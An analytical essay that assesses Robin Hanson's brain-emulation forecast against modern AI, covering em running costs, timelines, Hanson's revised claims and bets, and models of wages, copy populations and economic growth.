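1. The brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses. The reference model divides each neuron into five parts and updates everything 10,000 times a second. That takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98 percent of them for synapses.
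2. An H100, an Nvidia chip made for AI data centres, manages about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on this kind of work. The model would need about 200,000 of them.
3. Most of that work is wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so more than 99.9 percent of the updates compute that nothing happened. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives needs far fewer operations.
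4. Memory then becomes the limit. The chips have to hold the state of every synapse, including the extra information needed for learning. This comes to between one and 3.5 petabytes, depending on how many weak synapses the modeller can leave out. At 80 gigabytes a chip, that takes 10,000 to 40,000 chips.
5. At $2 per chip per hour, the total is $20,000 to $80,000.

Schons also arrives at about 20,000 chips for a human brain, although he starts from simpler neurons. The estimate still depends on several untested assumptions. No one has shown that a brain model keeps working after losing half or more of its synapses, or measured how quickly tens of thousands of chips can pass signals to each other in a simulation like this. The memo's detailed appendices were written largely with the AI model Claude, and the memo describes them as less polished than the rest.

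The same calculation implies a limit on the em's speed. The chips must all finish each step before starting the next, and at ten times human speed there isn't time to do the arithmetic for the neurons. The author puts the limit at about five times human speed. This is a serious problem for Hanson's forecast, in which the typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed. At five times, his era of one or two calendar years would contain at most ten years of em experience, which isn't enough for a single career. Specialised hardware might raise the limit, but the author thinks that above a hundred times human speed, sending one signal between machines would take the whole step.

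An em that runs at five times human speed does five hours of work per hour of chip rental. The cost per hour of its experience, *c*, therefore ranges from $4,000, for 10,000 chips at five times human speed, to $80,000, for 40,000 chips at human speed. To fall to a wage *w*, *c* must halve log₂(*c*/*w*) times. The table uses wages of $200 an hour, the memo's figure for a senior office worker, and $30 an hour, an example of a more ordinary wage. It assumes that costs halve every two years.

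| Chips and speed | Cost per hour of experience | Halvings to $200 | Years | Halvings to $30 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, five times human speed | $4,000 | 4.3 | 9 | 7.1 | 14 |
| 20,000, five times human speed | $8,000 | 5.3 | 11 | 8.1 | 16 |
| 20,000, human speed | $40,000 | 7.6 | 15 | 10.4 | 21 |
| 40,000, human speed | $80,000 | 8.6 | 17 | 11.4 | 23 |

On these assumptions, the cost of running an em would fall to a senior worker's pay between 2035 and 2043, and to an ordinary worker's between 2040 and 2049. Those dates mostly fall before Schons's date for the first human emulation. By 2048, after eleven halvings, the em that starts at $40,000 an hour would cost about $20 an hour. So running costs probably wouldn't delay the em economy if prices keep falling at this rate for two decades, but prices may not fall that steadily. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars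 to buy enough memory for a human brain model by 2019. In 2026, a million dollars would rent 20,000 H100s for 25 hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because memory on AI chips costs much more than ordinary memory, but it shows how badly a smooth trend can mislead.

Better software could also cut the cost. The memo cites an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to do the brain's cognitive work. If someone could compress an em into a network that needs only that much computation, about 15 H100s could supply the arithmetic, for $30 an hour. The author thinks such a network could reproduce the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but is much less confident that it could reproduce how their beliefs and memories develop over years.

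The more important comparison is with AI, which runs on the same chips. The 20,000 chips needed to run one em could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, and cheaper chips wouldn't change that ratio. An em would have to be worth more than a thousand copies of the model to justify using those chips. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026, equivalent to about 40 million H100s, could run only about 2,000 ems.

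### Ems after human-level AI

If human-level AI arrives first and quickly becomes much better than people at research, it would still need about a year or more to produce an em, according to the memo, because so much of the work is physical. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and researchers would need at least two batches to find the learning rules and check them. Emulating a mouse and comparing it with the real animal might then take two to four months, and scanning a human brain another two to four. If everything worked the first time, with $10 billion of equipment running in parallel, the total would be about six months, but several years is also possible.

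A scan destroys the brain, so a mistake can't be corrected by scanning the same person again. That is a good reason to expect delays, even with very capable AI in charge. Still, a year's delay would be short by ordinary standards. Ems could arrive soon after human-level AI, but machines would already be doing most office work by then.

More money might bring brain emulation before human-level AI if it came early enough. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and the memo's author guesses that they receive a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. The author agrees that spending on AI's scale would bring emulation forward considerably, but doubts that anyone will provide it before human-level AI exists. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists what smaller sums could buy: a fly-sized emulation for more than $100 million, an attempt at a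 mouse for more than $1 billion, and a human project, a decade or more from now, for more than $10 billion.

Money speeds up some steps much more than others. Twelve times as many microscopes and technicians would shorten a year's scanning to a month. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that understanding is harder to buy, and that is mostly what is needed to find the missing rules for learning. The field is also too small to spend a billion dollars quickly, because new staff need years of training. By the memo's estimate, a $100 million donation made before human-level AI arrives would bring the first em forward by about nine days.

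## Hanson's defence of the em forecast since 2016

Hanson has defended his forecast since *The Age of Em* came out, but his claim has changed. The book describes a world where ems arrive while other AI is still less than halfway to human level. By 2019 he was arguing that ems would matter soon after they became cheap, however good AI was by then. Progress in AI counts much less against this newer claim, and he gave it far higher odds than the earlier one. But some of his arguments for it work only if people are doing most of the world's mental work when ems arrive.

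### From 5 percent to 80 percent

Hanson stated the original claim in a short answer for a series called The World Transformed, saying that whole brain emulation was the biggest transformation coming in the next century and would "likely be the route to broadly capable artificial intelligence". He advised people to diversify what they own, because human wages would fall suddenly while the returns on capital and real estate rose. In the paperback's preface, he gave at least a 5 percent chance that both ems would come first and the book would be mostly right about what followed.

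On 9 July 2019 Hanson posted *Why Age of Em Will Happen* on Overcoming Bias, raised the figure to 80 percent, and offered to take bets as if the chance were only 50 percent. He now claimed that within the first D doublings of the economy after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period when more than X percent of world income pays for em work, and that the book will be a useful guide to the world during that period. He gave no values for D or X, but he thought the scenario would still be "pretty relevant" if ems earned only 10 percent of world income soon after they appeared.

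The old claim fails if AI reaches human level first, while the new one applies from when ems become cheap, whatever AI can do by then. Suppose trained networks already earned 90 percent of world income, and ems then earned the other 10 percent for a few months. With X set at 9, Hanson would win a bet on the new claim if the book described those months well, though he would have lost a bet on the old claim years earlier. He wrote that thinking through the arguments had made him "much more confident", but some of the rise from 5 to 80 percent must come from the easier claim, and there is no way to tell how much.

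The choice of D matters most if AI comes first. If D is five, ems have 75 years to win their share of income when the economy doubles every fifteen years, but only five months if AI has already pushed it to a doubling every month. The 80 percent also has to include the chance that ems ever become as cheap as an ordinary worker, which Hanson did not estimate separately.

### When an old technology survives

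Hanson expected ems to keep some work even when competing with good AI, because old technologies often survive alongside new ones. Cities are ten thousand years old, yet only about half the world's people live in them. Steel replaced wood in many structures, but builders still use plenty of wood. In other cases the new technology takes over nearly all of the use. Gravel still covers many roads, but asphalt carries most of the traffic.

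By his account, the outcome depends on how large the new technology's average advantage is compared with how much that advantage varies between uses. He gave no formula, but a simple one illustrates the idea. Suppose the advantage across all tasks follows a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *s*. The old technology keeps the tasks where the advantage is below zero, a share of Φ(−*m*/*s*), where Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below *x*.

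| Average advantage divided by spread (*m*/*s*) | Share of tasks the old technology keeps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 1.28 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

For ems to keep 10 percent of tasks, AI's average advantage over them could be at most about 1.3 times the spread in that advantage across tasks. Hanson thought the spread would be large because mental work covers a huge range of situations, people differ widely in their talents, and computer systems differ from each other even more. He compared mental work with physical work, where machines have long displaced people at a fairly steady pace. No "general" machine took over all physical tasks at once, and people still do many important ones by hand.

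Hanson thought a difference in hardware could overwhelm this variety. Human brains are stuck with biological hardware that hardly improves, while computers get better for every task at once, so people might quickly lose nearly everywhere. Ems would not have this handicap because they would run on the same computers as AI. They would differ from AI only in their software, and Hanson expected them to stay competitive at many tasks for a long time.

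### General models without a single inventor

Much of this depends on AI being a varied collection of tools. Hanson thought technologies that displace all others tend to arrive in one jump, from a few key innovations, and to share a simple common principle, while varied technologies build up from many small innovations. On this view, AI could displace ems quickly only if one team found a few insights that let it build a system better than all others at nearly all mental tasks. He called this scenario "pretty crazy" and thought only a small minority of people should explore it.

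In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Hanson repeated the point in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Hanson, 2023). He put the chance of a sudden AI takeover at much less than one percent, because it would need a single very large advance, a technology that broadly improves abilities, and a project that keeps a powerful technology secret for a long time. He considered each of these rare and the combination rarer still.

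Since then, one of the three has clearly happened, as language models are a technology that broadly improves abilities. But their progress has been fairly smooth, and several companies have stayed close to each other. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on more than 40 benchmarks, as "a bunch of lines going up". The achievements behind those lines are more striking. Models based on the same general method passed a bar exam in March 2023 and reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, then gold a year later.

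Hanson was right that no team would invent human-level AI in one leap, but wrong to conclude that AI would therefore remain a collection of separate tools. Training a large network on a great deal of data is a simple common principle, and developers have improved it through thousands of small steps. The result is one model that can write a contract and debug a program, and the next version is usually better at both. On the bell curve, AI's average advantage grows across most tasks together, which leaves fewer tasks where an older technology can survive.

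Jason Furman's view of his old workplace suggests how wide that range has become. Furman ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, a group of about 35 people who advise the president. In October 2026 he told the news site Axios that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 staff with current or future doctorates. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council did when he ran it.

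That is one expert's judgement, and Furman admits that the reaction was generally negative, including from friends and former colleagues. In Epoch's trials with its own staff's work, no model met the employee standard on any task, which is a reason for caution. But Furman was comparing AI with everyone from recent graduates to experienced academics, and he didn't need a separate tool for each of them. He also limited his estimate to reproducing the council's past work, and treated deciding what it should do in future as a different and more important question.

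In September 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of a big, lumpy innovation that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence, as could evidence that human brains have an importantly different architecture from those of other primates. He believed that human language and culture had come from several modest improvements to the brain. Deep learning is a fair candidate for the first kind of evidence, although developers needed years of extra hardware and data to find out how much it could do.

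### Does software rot faster than brains?

Another reason Hanson thought ems could keep some work was his belief that brains contain better software than programmers can write. He explained why in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, a January 2019 post on Overcoming Bias that treats the structures in a brain as a kind of code.

The theory uses two ideas from software engineering. Abstraction means replacing many similar pieces of code with a single, more general piece. Modularity means limiting how much the parts of a system depend on each other, so that a change in one part forces few changes elsewhere. A programmer with a new problem usually starts a new file, keeps it fairly separate from the existing code, and spends only limited effort on organising it well. The resulting software is modular but badly organised.

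Evolution couldn't start new code from scratch as programmers can. Brains use a lot of energy and space, and because evolution never separated software from hardware, extra code needed extra brain tissue. Evolution therefore had to keep finding ways to make the same tissue do more. Hanson thought that over eons this produced code that is tangled and hard to split up, but much better integrated and more abstract than anything people write.

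He also used the theory to explain why artificial software "rots", becoming more fragile and harder to change as programmers adapt it to new conditions, until they give up and write a replacement. People lose some mental flexibility with age, but he saw little sign of rot in the parts of the brain that evolved long ago and let each new person learn. He concluded that making artificial software as good as brains at the tasks where brains excel would long require unrealistically large investments. He expected brains to manage the big picture and artificial code to handle narrow details that change quickly.

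Some researchers reject his description of the brain. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, calls modularity critical to how efficiently humans learn and how well they generalise. He connects this with the No Free Lunch Theorem, which implies that no learning method is best when averaged over every possible problem, so a learner does well only if its structure suits the problems it meets. Hanson accepted that the brain has identifiable parts but argued that they can't do much on their own. If Salatiello is right, Hanson was wrong to credit the brain's strengths to its lack of modularity.

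Hanson's description of artificial software has dated more. He was writing about code that people type, and mentioned only in passing that statistical analysis of large datasets produces "a few parts" of it. A trained network is much closer to what he says about brains. It is a tangled, densely connected package that does many small calculations in parallel, and it is hard to cut out a piece that does something useful alone. Training takes months rather than eons, but it imposes something like the shortage of space in brain evolution. A network with a fixed number of weights can't memorise all the text it trains on, so it does better if it finds representations that serve many purposes. By Hanson's reasoning, that pressure should produce integrated and abstract software.

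Trained networks go out of date, and companies mostly train each new language model from scratch, as Hanson would expect of software that rots. But each new model has usually been better than the last. Because companies plan to replace these models anyway, rot is a much less serious handicap for them than for software that programmers need years to rebuild by hand.

Hanson suggested a test of his theory. Evolution wrote the code in brains, and brains write ordinary software. He called software written by other software "code-cubed" and predicted that it would be even more modular, less well organised and quicker to rot. His example was a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into instructions a machine can run. When programmers change the text, they run the compiler again and discard the old instructions instead of editing them. A commenter gave similar examples, such as code that a tool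 generates from the layout of a database. Programmers regenerate it whenever the layout changes and rarely edit it by hand.

These examples support the prediction for simple generators, which follow fixed rules and can't take account of the rest of the program. A language model has learned from programs that people wrote, and it can read the surrounding code before changing it, so its code might last about as well as a person's. A fair test would compare how much work it takes to keep changing AI-written and human-written programs over many years. Language models haven't been writing whole programs for long enough to give a clear answer. Even if their code rots faster, models that can rewrite a program easily also make the rot easier to fix.

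### Winning tasks back from AI

Hanson expected ems to take back many tasks that people had recently lost to computers, as well as keep software from taking the jobs that people still had. Suppose a firm replaces a bookkeeper who earns $50 an hour with software that does the same work for $20. If an em can do the work for $5, the firm will replace the software with the em. Hanson expected ems to become much cheaper than humans soon after they appeared, so he thought they would replace software in many tasks within a short time.

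But the em in the example gets the job only if it is cheaper than the software as well as the bookkeeper, and it wouldn't be if the software cost 50 cents an hour. Hanson assumed that ems and AI would compete on roughly equal terms once they had access to the same hardware, but they wouldn't if one needed far more of it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the chips for one em could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. The memo's author also thinks that ems will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at mental work, even after engineers compress them.

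The bell curve shows how much variety Hanson would need to overcome this. Suppose AI is on average a thousand times cheaper than an em, or three factors of ten. For ems to keep 10 percent of tasks, the standard deviation would have to be 3 ÷ 1.28, or about 2.3 factors of ten. The relative cost of using an em would then typically vary between tasks by a factor of around 200, which is a lot for two kinds of worker that can both read, write and use a computer.

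A good reply is that cost comparisons don't matter if the AI can't do the job at all, because a thousand copies of a model that lacks good judgement may be no better than one. If AI stayed weak at some kinds of work for decades, ems could earn high wages there. This is the best case for the revised forecast, and it requires a lasting gap in AI's abilities. Epoch found real gaps in November 2026, but the best models were closing them quickly, and emulation is probably decades away.

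Hanson's theory of code raises another problem for ems. He argued that each kind of code has momentum. Firms have invested in the code that does a task now, and that code connects most easily with neighbouring tasks done by the same kind of code, so tasks clump together. In 2019 this favoured ems, because brains did most mental work and an em could take over a person's job without anyone reorganising the office. If ems arrive after firms have moved most of their work to trained networks, the momentum will favour the networks. Hanson removed the order of arrival from his claim, but the order still affects how likely the claim is to be true.

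### The bets with Barnett and on GPT revenue

Hanson wins his bet with Barnett if em-like automation contributes more to GDP than AGI-like automation does once US labour force participation falls below 10 percent. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means de novo AI. The Metaculus question about the bet is whether ems will come before AGI.

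Under these terms, Hanson could win even if AI reached human level years before ems, provided firms were slow to replace people and ems had overtaken AI by the time participation fell below 10 percent. This scenario is closer to his 2019 claim than to the one in the book. Winning this way would still be difficult, because ems would have to produce more than AI across the whole US economy, whereas his revised forecast requires only a tenth of world income.

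In autumn 2024, forecasters gave Hanson a 3 percent chance. Barnett's question may take decades to settle, and 3 percent looks about right for such a narrow scenario. The bet is still open because US participation remains far above 10 percent.

His other bet was that OpenAI's GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. In autumn 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 1 percent chance of winning. He was wrong by a wide margin. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* cites CNBC for OpenAI revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025. Revenue was roughly tripling each year, which puts 2024 revenue above $4 billion.

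This bet is Hanson's clearest failed prediction about language models, because it had a number and a date. But it was only about whether the models would sell. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was roughly a hundredth of one percent of world output, which is compatible with his broader view that AI will take a long time to change the economy.

### Dates, centuries and a pause in innovation

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away. In January 2020 he wrote that tracing all of the brain's signals might take a century or more, and that people might make artificial brains within a few centuries.

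In 2023 Hanson restated his position on AI risk in a post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply on LessWrong, quotes at length. He still expected a decade-long transition to much faster growth, but dated it only to "sometime in the next few centuries". He thought AI would be the most likely cause, perhaps as brain emulations, "but perhaps also in more alien forms". He added that ems, "if they exist", could do even better than people in a world full of AI-run organisations.

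In 2023 Hanson kept the book's growth trend and transition but no longer named ems as the cause, which is a large change.

The reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, objects to the trend itself and asks for a rule that would show when a trend applies. If someone dropped a 100-megaton bomb on New York, people would work out the damage from physics, and nobody would object that earlier economic transitions took longer than an explosion. On this view, a forecaster has to understand how a technology works before deciding which trend it belongs to. In the comments, someone who is presumably Hanson complained that the post offered no other way to estimate rates of change and only appealed to uncertainty. Another LessWrong post, *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, argues that the forecast is too precise, because anyone predicting a fourth transition from three earlier ones should have massive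 error bars.

Both critics raise reasonable objections that apply to ems as much as to AI. The trend gives some reason to expect faster growth at some point, but very little reason to expect a decade of warning.

Hanson also discussed timing with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The episode's list of topics includes a comparison of ems with language models, rot in software and in the human brain, and "a several century innovation pause", followed by "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years". The heading about human-level AI could equally be Hanson's forecast or a question about whether AI can arrive in that time, before innovation stops. If it is a forecast, he had shortened his 2019 estimate by at least ten years, and perhaps by much more.

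The pause refers to Hanson's concern that a shrinking population would halt innovation. In spring 2025, a commenter on Overcoming Bias quoted him as saying that transformative AI would likely come eventually, though perhaps not before such a pause. The post compared AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, which took decades to change the economy because firms had to reorganise around them.

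His readers disagreed about whether AI would be as slow. One pointed out that the US built its interstate highways in the 1950s and 1960s but didn't see their full effect on logistics until the 1980s and 1990s. Others argued that AI is different because it can do some of the reorganising itself. Someone, presumably Hanson, replied that AI systems "aren't remotely up to the task" and wouldn't be soon. When a reader invited him to bet on unemployment or on AI's economic impact at the end of the decade, the answer was that neither would go far outside the usual range.

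Slow adoption of AI would help ems and give emulation researchers more time. If firms take decades to reorganise around AI, people will still hold many of the jobs that depend on close coordination with other people, and ems could take over those jobs directly. But a pause in innovation would probably hurt ems more than AI. If the pause began in 60 to 90 years and emulation needed a century or more, ems would have to wait until it ended, while AI might arrive before it began. On Hanson's own later dates, AI could easily come first by several centuries.

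Hanson hasn't given up the em scenario. In 2026 he gave a talk at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico under the book's full title, *The Age of Em: Work, Love and Life When Robots Rule the Earth*.

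## Wages, population and growth when trained networks are copied

Hanson worked out much of the economics of the em world for thinking machines in general. *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998) models growth with "uploads or AIs". In the model, wages fall, the number of machine workers explodes, and the economy grows about ten times as fast as it does now. The equations don't assume that the machines have human minds, so these results could hold even if nobody ever scans a brain. But companies own their language models, whereas an em might own itself, and language models are much better at some jobs than at others. These differences affect who gains and when.

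### Why pay falls towards running cost

Suppose a kind of work pays *w* dollars an hour, and a copy that can do it costs *c* dollars an hour to run. Anyone who makes another copy gains *w* − *c* for every hour it works, so copying is profitable as long as *w* is above *c*. Each new copy adds to the supply of that work, and buyers will take the extra hours only at a lower price. Pay therefore drops until *w* = *c*, when another copy would bring no profit.

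The argument requires a worker that its owner can copy cheaply, copies of roughly equal skill, and several competing copiers. It applies to instances (running copies of a trained network) as well as to ems. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarises a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo that reaches the same result for AI, with wages converging to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

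Running cost includes the hardware's loss of value. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* shows that if investors want interest at a rate *I*, and a computer's price *P* falls at a rate *d*, the computer must earn (*I* + *d*) × *P* a year. If interest is 5 percent and prices halve every two years, a rate of about 35 percent, a $100,000 computer must earn about $40,000 a year. Of that, $5,000 is interest and the rest makes up for its falling price. At 8,000 working hours a year, it must earn $5 an hour before electricity. Two years later a new computer costs $50,000 and needs to earn only $2.50 an hour, so the old one can earn only $2.50 too. Pay therefore falls as fast as computer prices.

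Developers also have to recover the cost of training. If training costs *F*, running a copy costs *c* per hour, and the copies sell *N* hours of work, the average hourly price must reach *c* + *F*/*N*. A billion dollars of training adds $10 an hour when spread over 100 million hours, but 10 cents when spread over 10 billion. Ems have similar costs, because somebody must pay for the scan and for training in any new profession. In 1994 Hanson compared training uploads to developing software, which companies sell for much more than it costs to make another copy.

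### A contract lawyer and her copies

Hanson's 1994 example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start without her spouse or her possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living on what it could earn, even if it began in debt for its own hardware. Her reservation wage, the lowest pay for the copy at which she would agree, is *c* + *m*, where *c* is the copy's running cost and *m* is what she wants on top of that.

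Capable lawyers willing to work for low wages keep copying themselves until pay falls to the lowest they would work for. Hanson thought a few such lawyers would be enough to push wages down this far, provided there were too many of them to collude to keep wages up. Pay across the profession then drops to what the least demanding capable lawyer will accept, and her copies make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

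The figures here are invented to compare this with a trained network. Human lawyers sell 20 million hours of contract work a year at $200 an hour. At a price of *w*, buyers want 20 million × (200/*w*)^1.5 hours, so a 1 percent price cut brings in about 1.5 percent more work. An em and an instance each cost $20 an hour to run. The em wants $5 an hour more than that, and each AI company has to spend $1 billion a year on training to stay in the market. The last column gives an estimate of how much better off buyers are than when they paid $200 an hour.

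| Who supplies the work | Price per hour | Hours sold per year | Income above running cost | Gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lawyers | $200 | 20 million | Not applicable | None |
| Many competing ems | $25 | 453 million | $2.3 billion, to the ems | $14.6 billion |
| One copy clan that limits its numbers | $75 | 87 million | $4.8 billion, to the clan | $5.1 billion |
| One AI company | $60 | 122 million | $4.9 billion, of which $1 billion pays for training | $6.6 billion |
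| Four AI companies that just cover their costs | $34 | 285 million | $4 billion, all spent on training | $11.4 billion |
| Four AI companies in a price war | $20 | 632 million | None, so each loses $1 billion | $17.3 billion |

With this demand, a lone supplier makes the most profit by charging three times what another hour costs it. The AI company would charge $60 and the clan, whose members want their extra $5, would charge $75. Hanson expected some clans to behave like this. He suggested that they might decide centrally how many copies to make, so that no copy could undercut the others by copying itself.

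When four AI companies share the market, each sells about 71 million hours, so *F*/*N* is $14 and the price is $34. That price isn't stable, because once a company has paid for training, it gains by charging slightly less than its rivals. The price falls to $20, and then no one can afford to train the next model. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell worries about something like this. In some models of growth, innovators need a temporary monopoly to recover what they spend, but makers of language models have so little protection from competitors that each spends heavily on a better model and is soon overtaken.

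Today's AI market has several closely matched developers, so it resembles the last two rows more than the single-company row. This competition is good for buyers while it lasts, but it may slow the arrival of better models. The figures also depend on how much more work people buy when it gets cheaper. If a 1 percent price cut led people to buy only half a percent more work, total spending on contract lawyers would fall, and a single AI company would profit most by charging just under $200.

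The table uses the same cost for an em and an instance. If an em needs a thousand times as much hardware, as current estimates suggest, ems would get none of the work.

### Who keeps the difference

In the row with many ems, $2.3 billion a year goes to the workers. Each em earns only $5 an hour more than it costs to run, but it keeps that money and can save it, invest it, or use it to pay off the loan for its hardware. Hanson expected lenders to protect themselves by refusing to lend to an em if another member of its clan had deliberately defaulted, or by lending to the clan as a whole.

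An instance has no reservation wage, because nobody needs its agreement to copy it, and it has no debts or savings. Its owner will run it for any price above its $20 running cost and keeps all the income left after that cost, so none goes to workers. On the same hardware, the instance's price can therefore fall $5 lower than the em's.

In Hanson's 1998 model, whoever pays to create a machine worker must recover the money from its earnings, "via either autonomous machines who repay their debts, or via directly owned machines". The growth rate is the same in both cases because the equations don't depend on who receives the income. Hanson defended low em wages partly on the grounds that ems would choose them, as parents choose children over a richer life. That defence doesn't apply to instances of a trained network, because their owner decides how many copies to run.

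Chip owners may gain more than AI companies at first. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) suggests that computing power may earn very high returns until enough of it exists, and then the same return as ordinary capital. This is because the running cost, *c*, is a market price. If many firms want to run instances at once, they bid up the rent on chips, and pay for the work does not fall as far. Part of the running cost is then profit for chip owners, until chip production meets demand.

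### How many copies

Hanson called the effect of machine intelligence on wages and population "Malthusian". The economist Anton Korinek explains the term in Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026). Before the Industrial Revolution, whenever the economy produced more, the population grew until the average person was back at subsistence.

In Hanson's 1998 example, output grows at 45 percent a year and the price of computers falls at 35 percent. The number of machine workers grows at the sum of the two rates, about 80 percent, and doubles roughly every ten months. Output takes eighteen months to double, so the market value of what each machine worker produces keeps falling. The contract lawyers follow the same pattern. At $25 an hour, competing ems sell as many hours as 226,000 human lawyers would, while the original profession had 10,000.

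For ems, Hanson had to explain why so many would accept subsistence pay. In 1994 he wrote that their numbers could be limited either by values, if almost no capable em thought another copy worth making at such low pay, or by subsistence, if ems couldn't afford to work for less. He admitted that few people who would make productive ems would accept subsistence wages, but he expected selection to favour those few and investors to speed this up by lending to them.

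A trained network has no preferences about being copied that could limit its numbers, so the population grows until pay falls to the cost of running a copy. The wage result is therefore stronger for trained networks than for ems, as long as the networks can do the job. Hanson also seems to see the two cases as closely related, since he discussed a "move back to a Malthusian world" in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution that was largely about AI.

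Hardware limits how many copies can run for now. The LessWrong memo on the cost of ems implies that one copy of a leading AI model takes between 8 and 16 H100 chips. The world's AI chips, equivalent to about 40 million H100s, could hold 2.5 to 5 million copies. Each copy can usually answer many users at once, so it does more work than one person could. Even so, there aren't yet enough chips to replace a large share of the world's billions of workers.

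### When human pay rises, and when it collapses

So far *w* has been the pay for work that copies can do, but what happens to people also depends on the work that copies can't do. In Hanson's simplest 1998 model, machines can replace a human in any job, as ems with good robot bodies roughly could. Human wages rise with output until machine workers become worth buying, then fall with the price of computers.

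His other version suits trained networks better. It ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. As computers get cheaper, they take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest, then those where it is larger. Every job makes the others more valuable, so a machine that does the bookkeeping well raises the pay of the person who uses the accounts. Wages can therefore rise for a long time while machines take over a growing share of jobs.

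Hanson gives an example in which the human advantage over machines is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of jobs to doing three quarters in four years. His equations imply that output per person grows 2.25-fold in that time while the number of jobs left to humans shrinks to a third of what it was, so wages fall by a quarter.

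Korinek and Suh describe a similar turning point. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity. Production needs all the tasks, and it is hard to make up for a shortage of one with more of another. Early automation raises wages, because machines make the simple tasks abundant and people supply what is still scarce. Later, the same number of people work on a shrinking set of tasks. Once labour is as plentiful in those tasks as machinery is in the automated ones, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

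Wages can collapse long before machines can do every task. Korinek and Suh's model starts with 61 percent of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital for every unit of labour. If the capital stock stayed fixed, those figures imply that wages would fall by about 64 percent, reaching their lowest point when machines could do 82 percent of tasks. Investment delays the fall by giving people more machinery to work with, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their fastest scenario, with full automation in five years, wages collapse after about three years.

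In one of their scenarios, which closely resembles the present position of trained networks, machines rapidly automate a large share of tasks, such as office jobs, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start rising again after about nine years, once the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce. Wages would probably not recover in an em economy, because an em can learn any of the remaining tasks. Early ems might lack good bodies, though, and Hanson noted in 1994 that janitors should keep their jobs longer than programmers.

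*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* makes a similar point about robots. If physical tasks take far more computing power to automate than mental ones, people can keep doing them for a long time, and wages keep a share of output. Korinek estimates that purely mental work is only 10 to 20 percent of the economy. Even very good language models would leave most jobs partly to people until robots improve.

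Some buyers may also want a human to do the work. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and show that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Hanson's 1998 paper describes a similar case in which people pay for the status of being served by a real person. If human-only work keeps 5 percent of output, wages rise as the world economy grows.

*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out that workers' total pay can rise even as their share of output shrinks. If total output grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60 percent to 10, total pay still rises by two thirds. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall because a worker can never be worth more than a machine, and one machine's output stays fixed. In Hanson's model, they fall further because computers keep getting cheaper. If chips became scarce, wages would rise under Hanson's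 formula.

### How fast output could grow

Hanson's forecast that an em economy would double monthly extends the pattern of growth under foraging, farming and industry. On The Jim Rutt Show, he also explained why growth could speed up. Today's economy is held back by the slow supply of new people, since firms can build a factory in a year or two but a new worker takes about twenty years. That limit disappears if factories can make workers.

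Hanson's 1998 model takes an economy in which labour receives 25 percent of output, computers 2 percent and other capital 50 percent. If computer prices halve every two years and the human population grows at 1.5 percent a year, output grows at 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. If machines can replace people, labour gets cheaper and multiplies quickly, as computers do, and output grows at 45 percent a year, doubling every 18 months. If buyers insist on human workers for a fifth of labour's share, doubling takes 27 months.

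A copy of a trained network that can do a worker's job removes the same limit on growth as an em. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the economy's growth depends on how quickly robots, chips and factories can reproduce all their components, perhaps every few months. This scenario requires no brain scans, but it assumes that engineers quickly work out how to control robots.

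| Forecast or scenario | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, from today's AI | Adds about 0.06 points | Almost unchanged |
| Aghion and Bunel, from today's AI | Adds about 1 point | Somewhat shorter |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | 2% | 35 years |
| Korinek and Suh, after full automation | 18% | About 4 years |
| GATE, average up to 2034 | About 29%, if counted from 2025 | About 2.7 years |
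| Hanson's 1998 model | 45% | 18 months |
| Shulman | Not stated | A few months |
| *The Age of Em* | Over 400,000% | 1 month |

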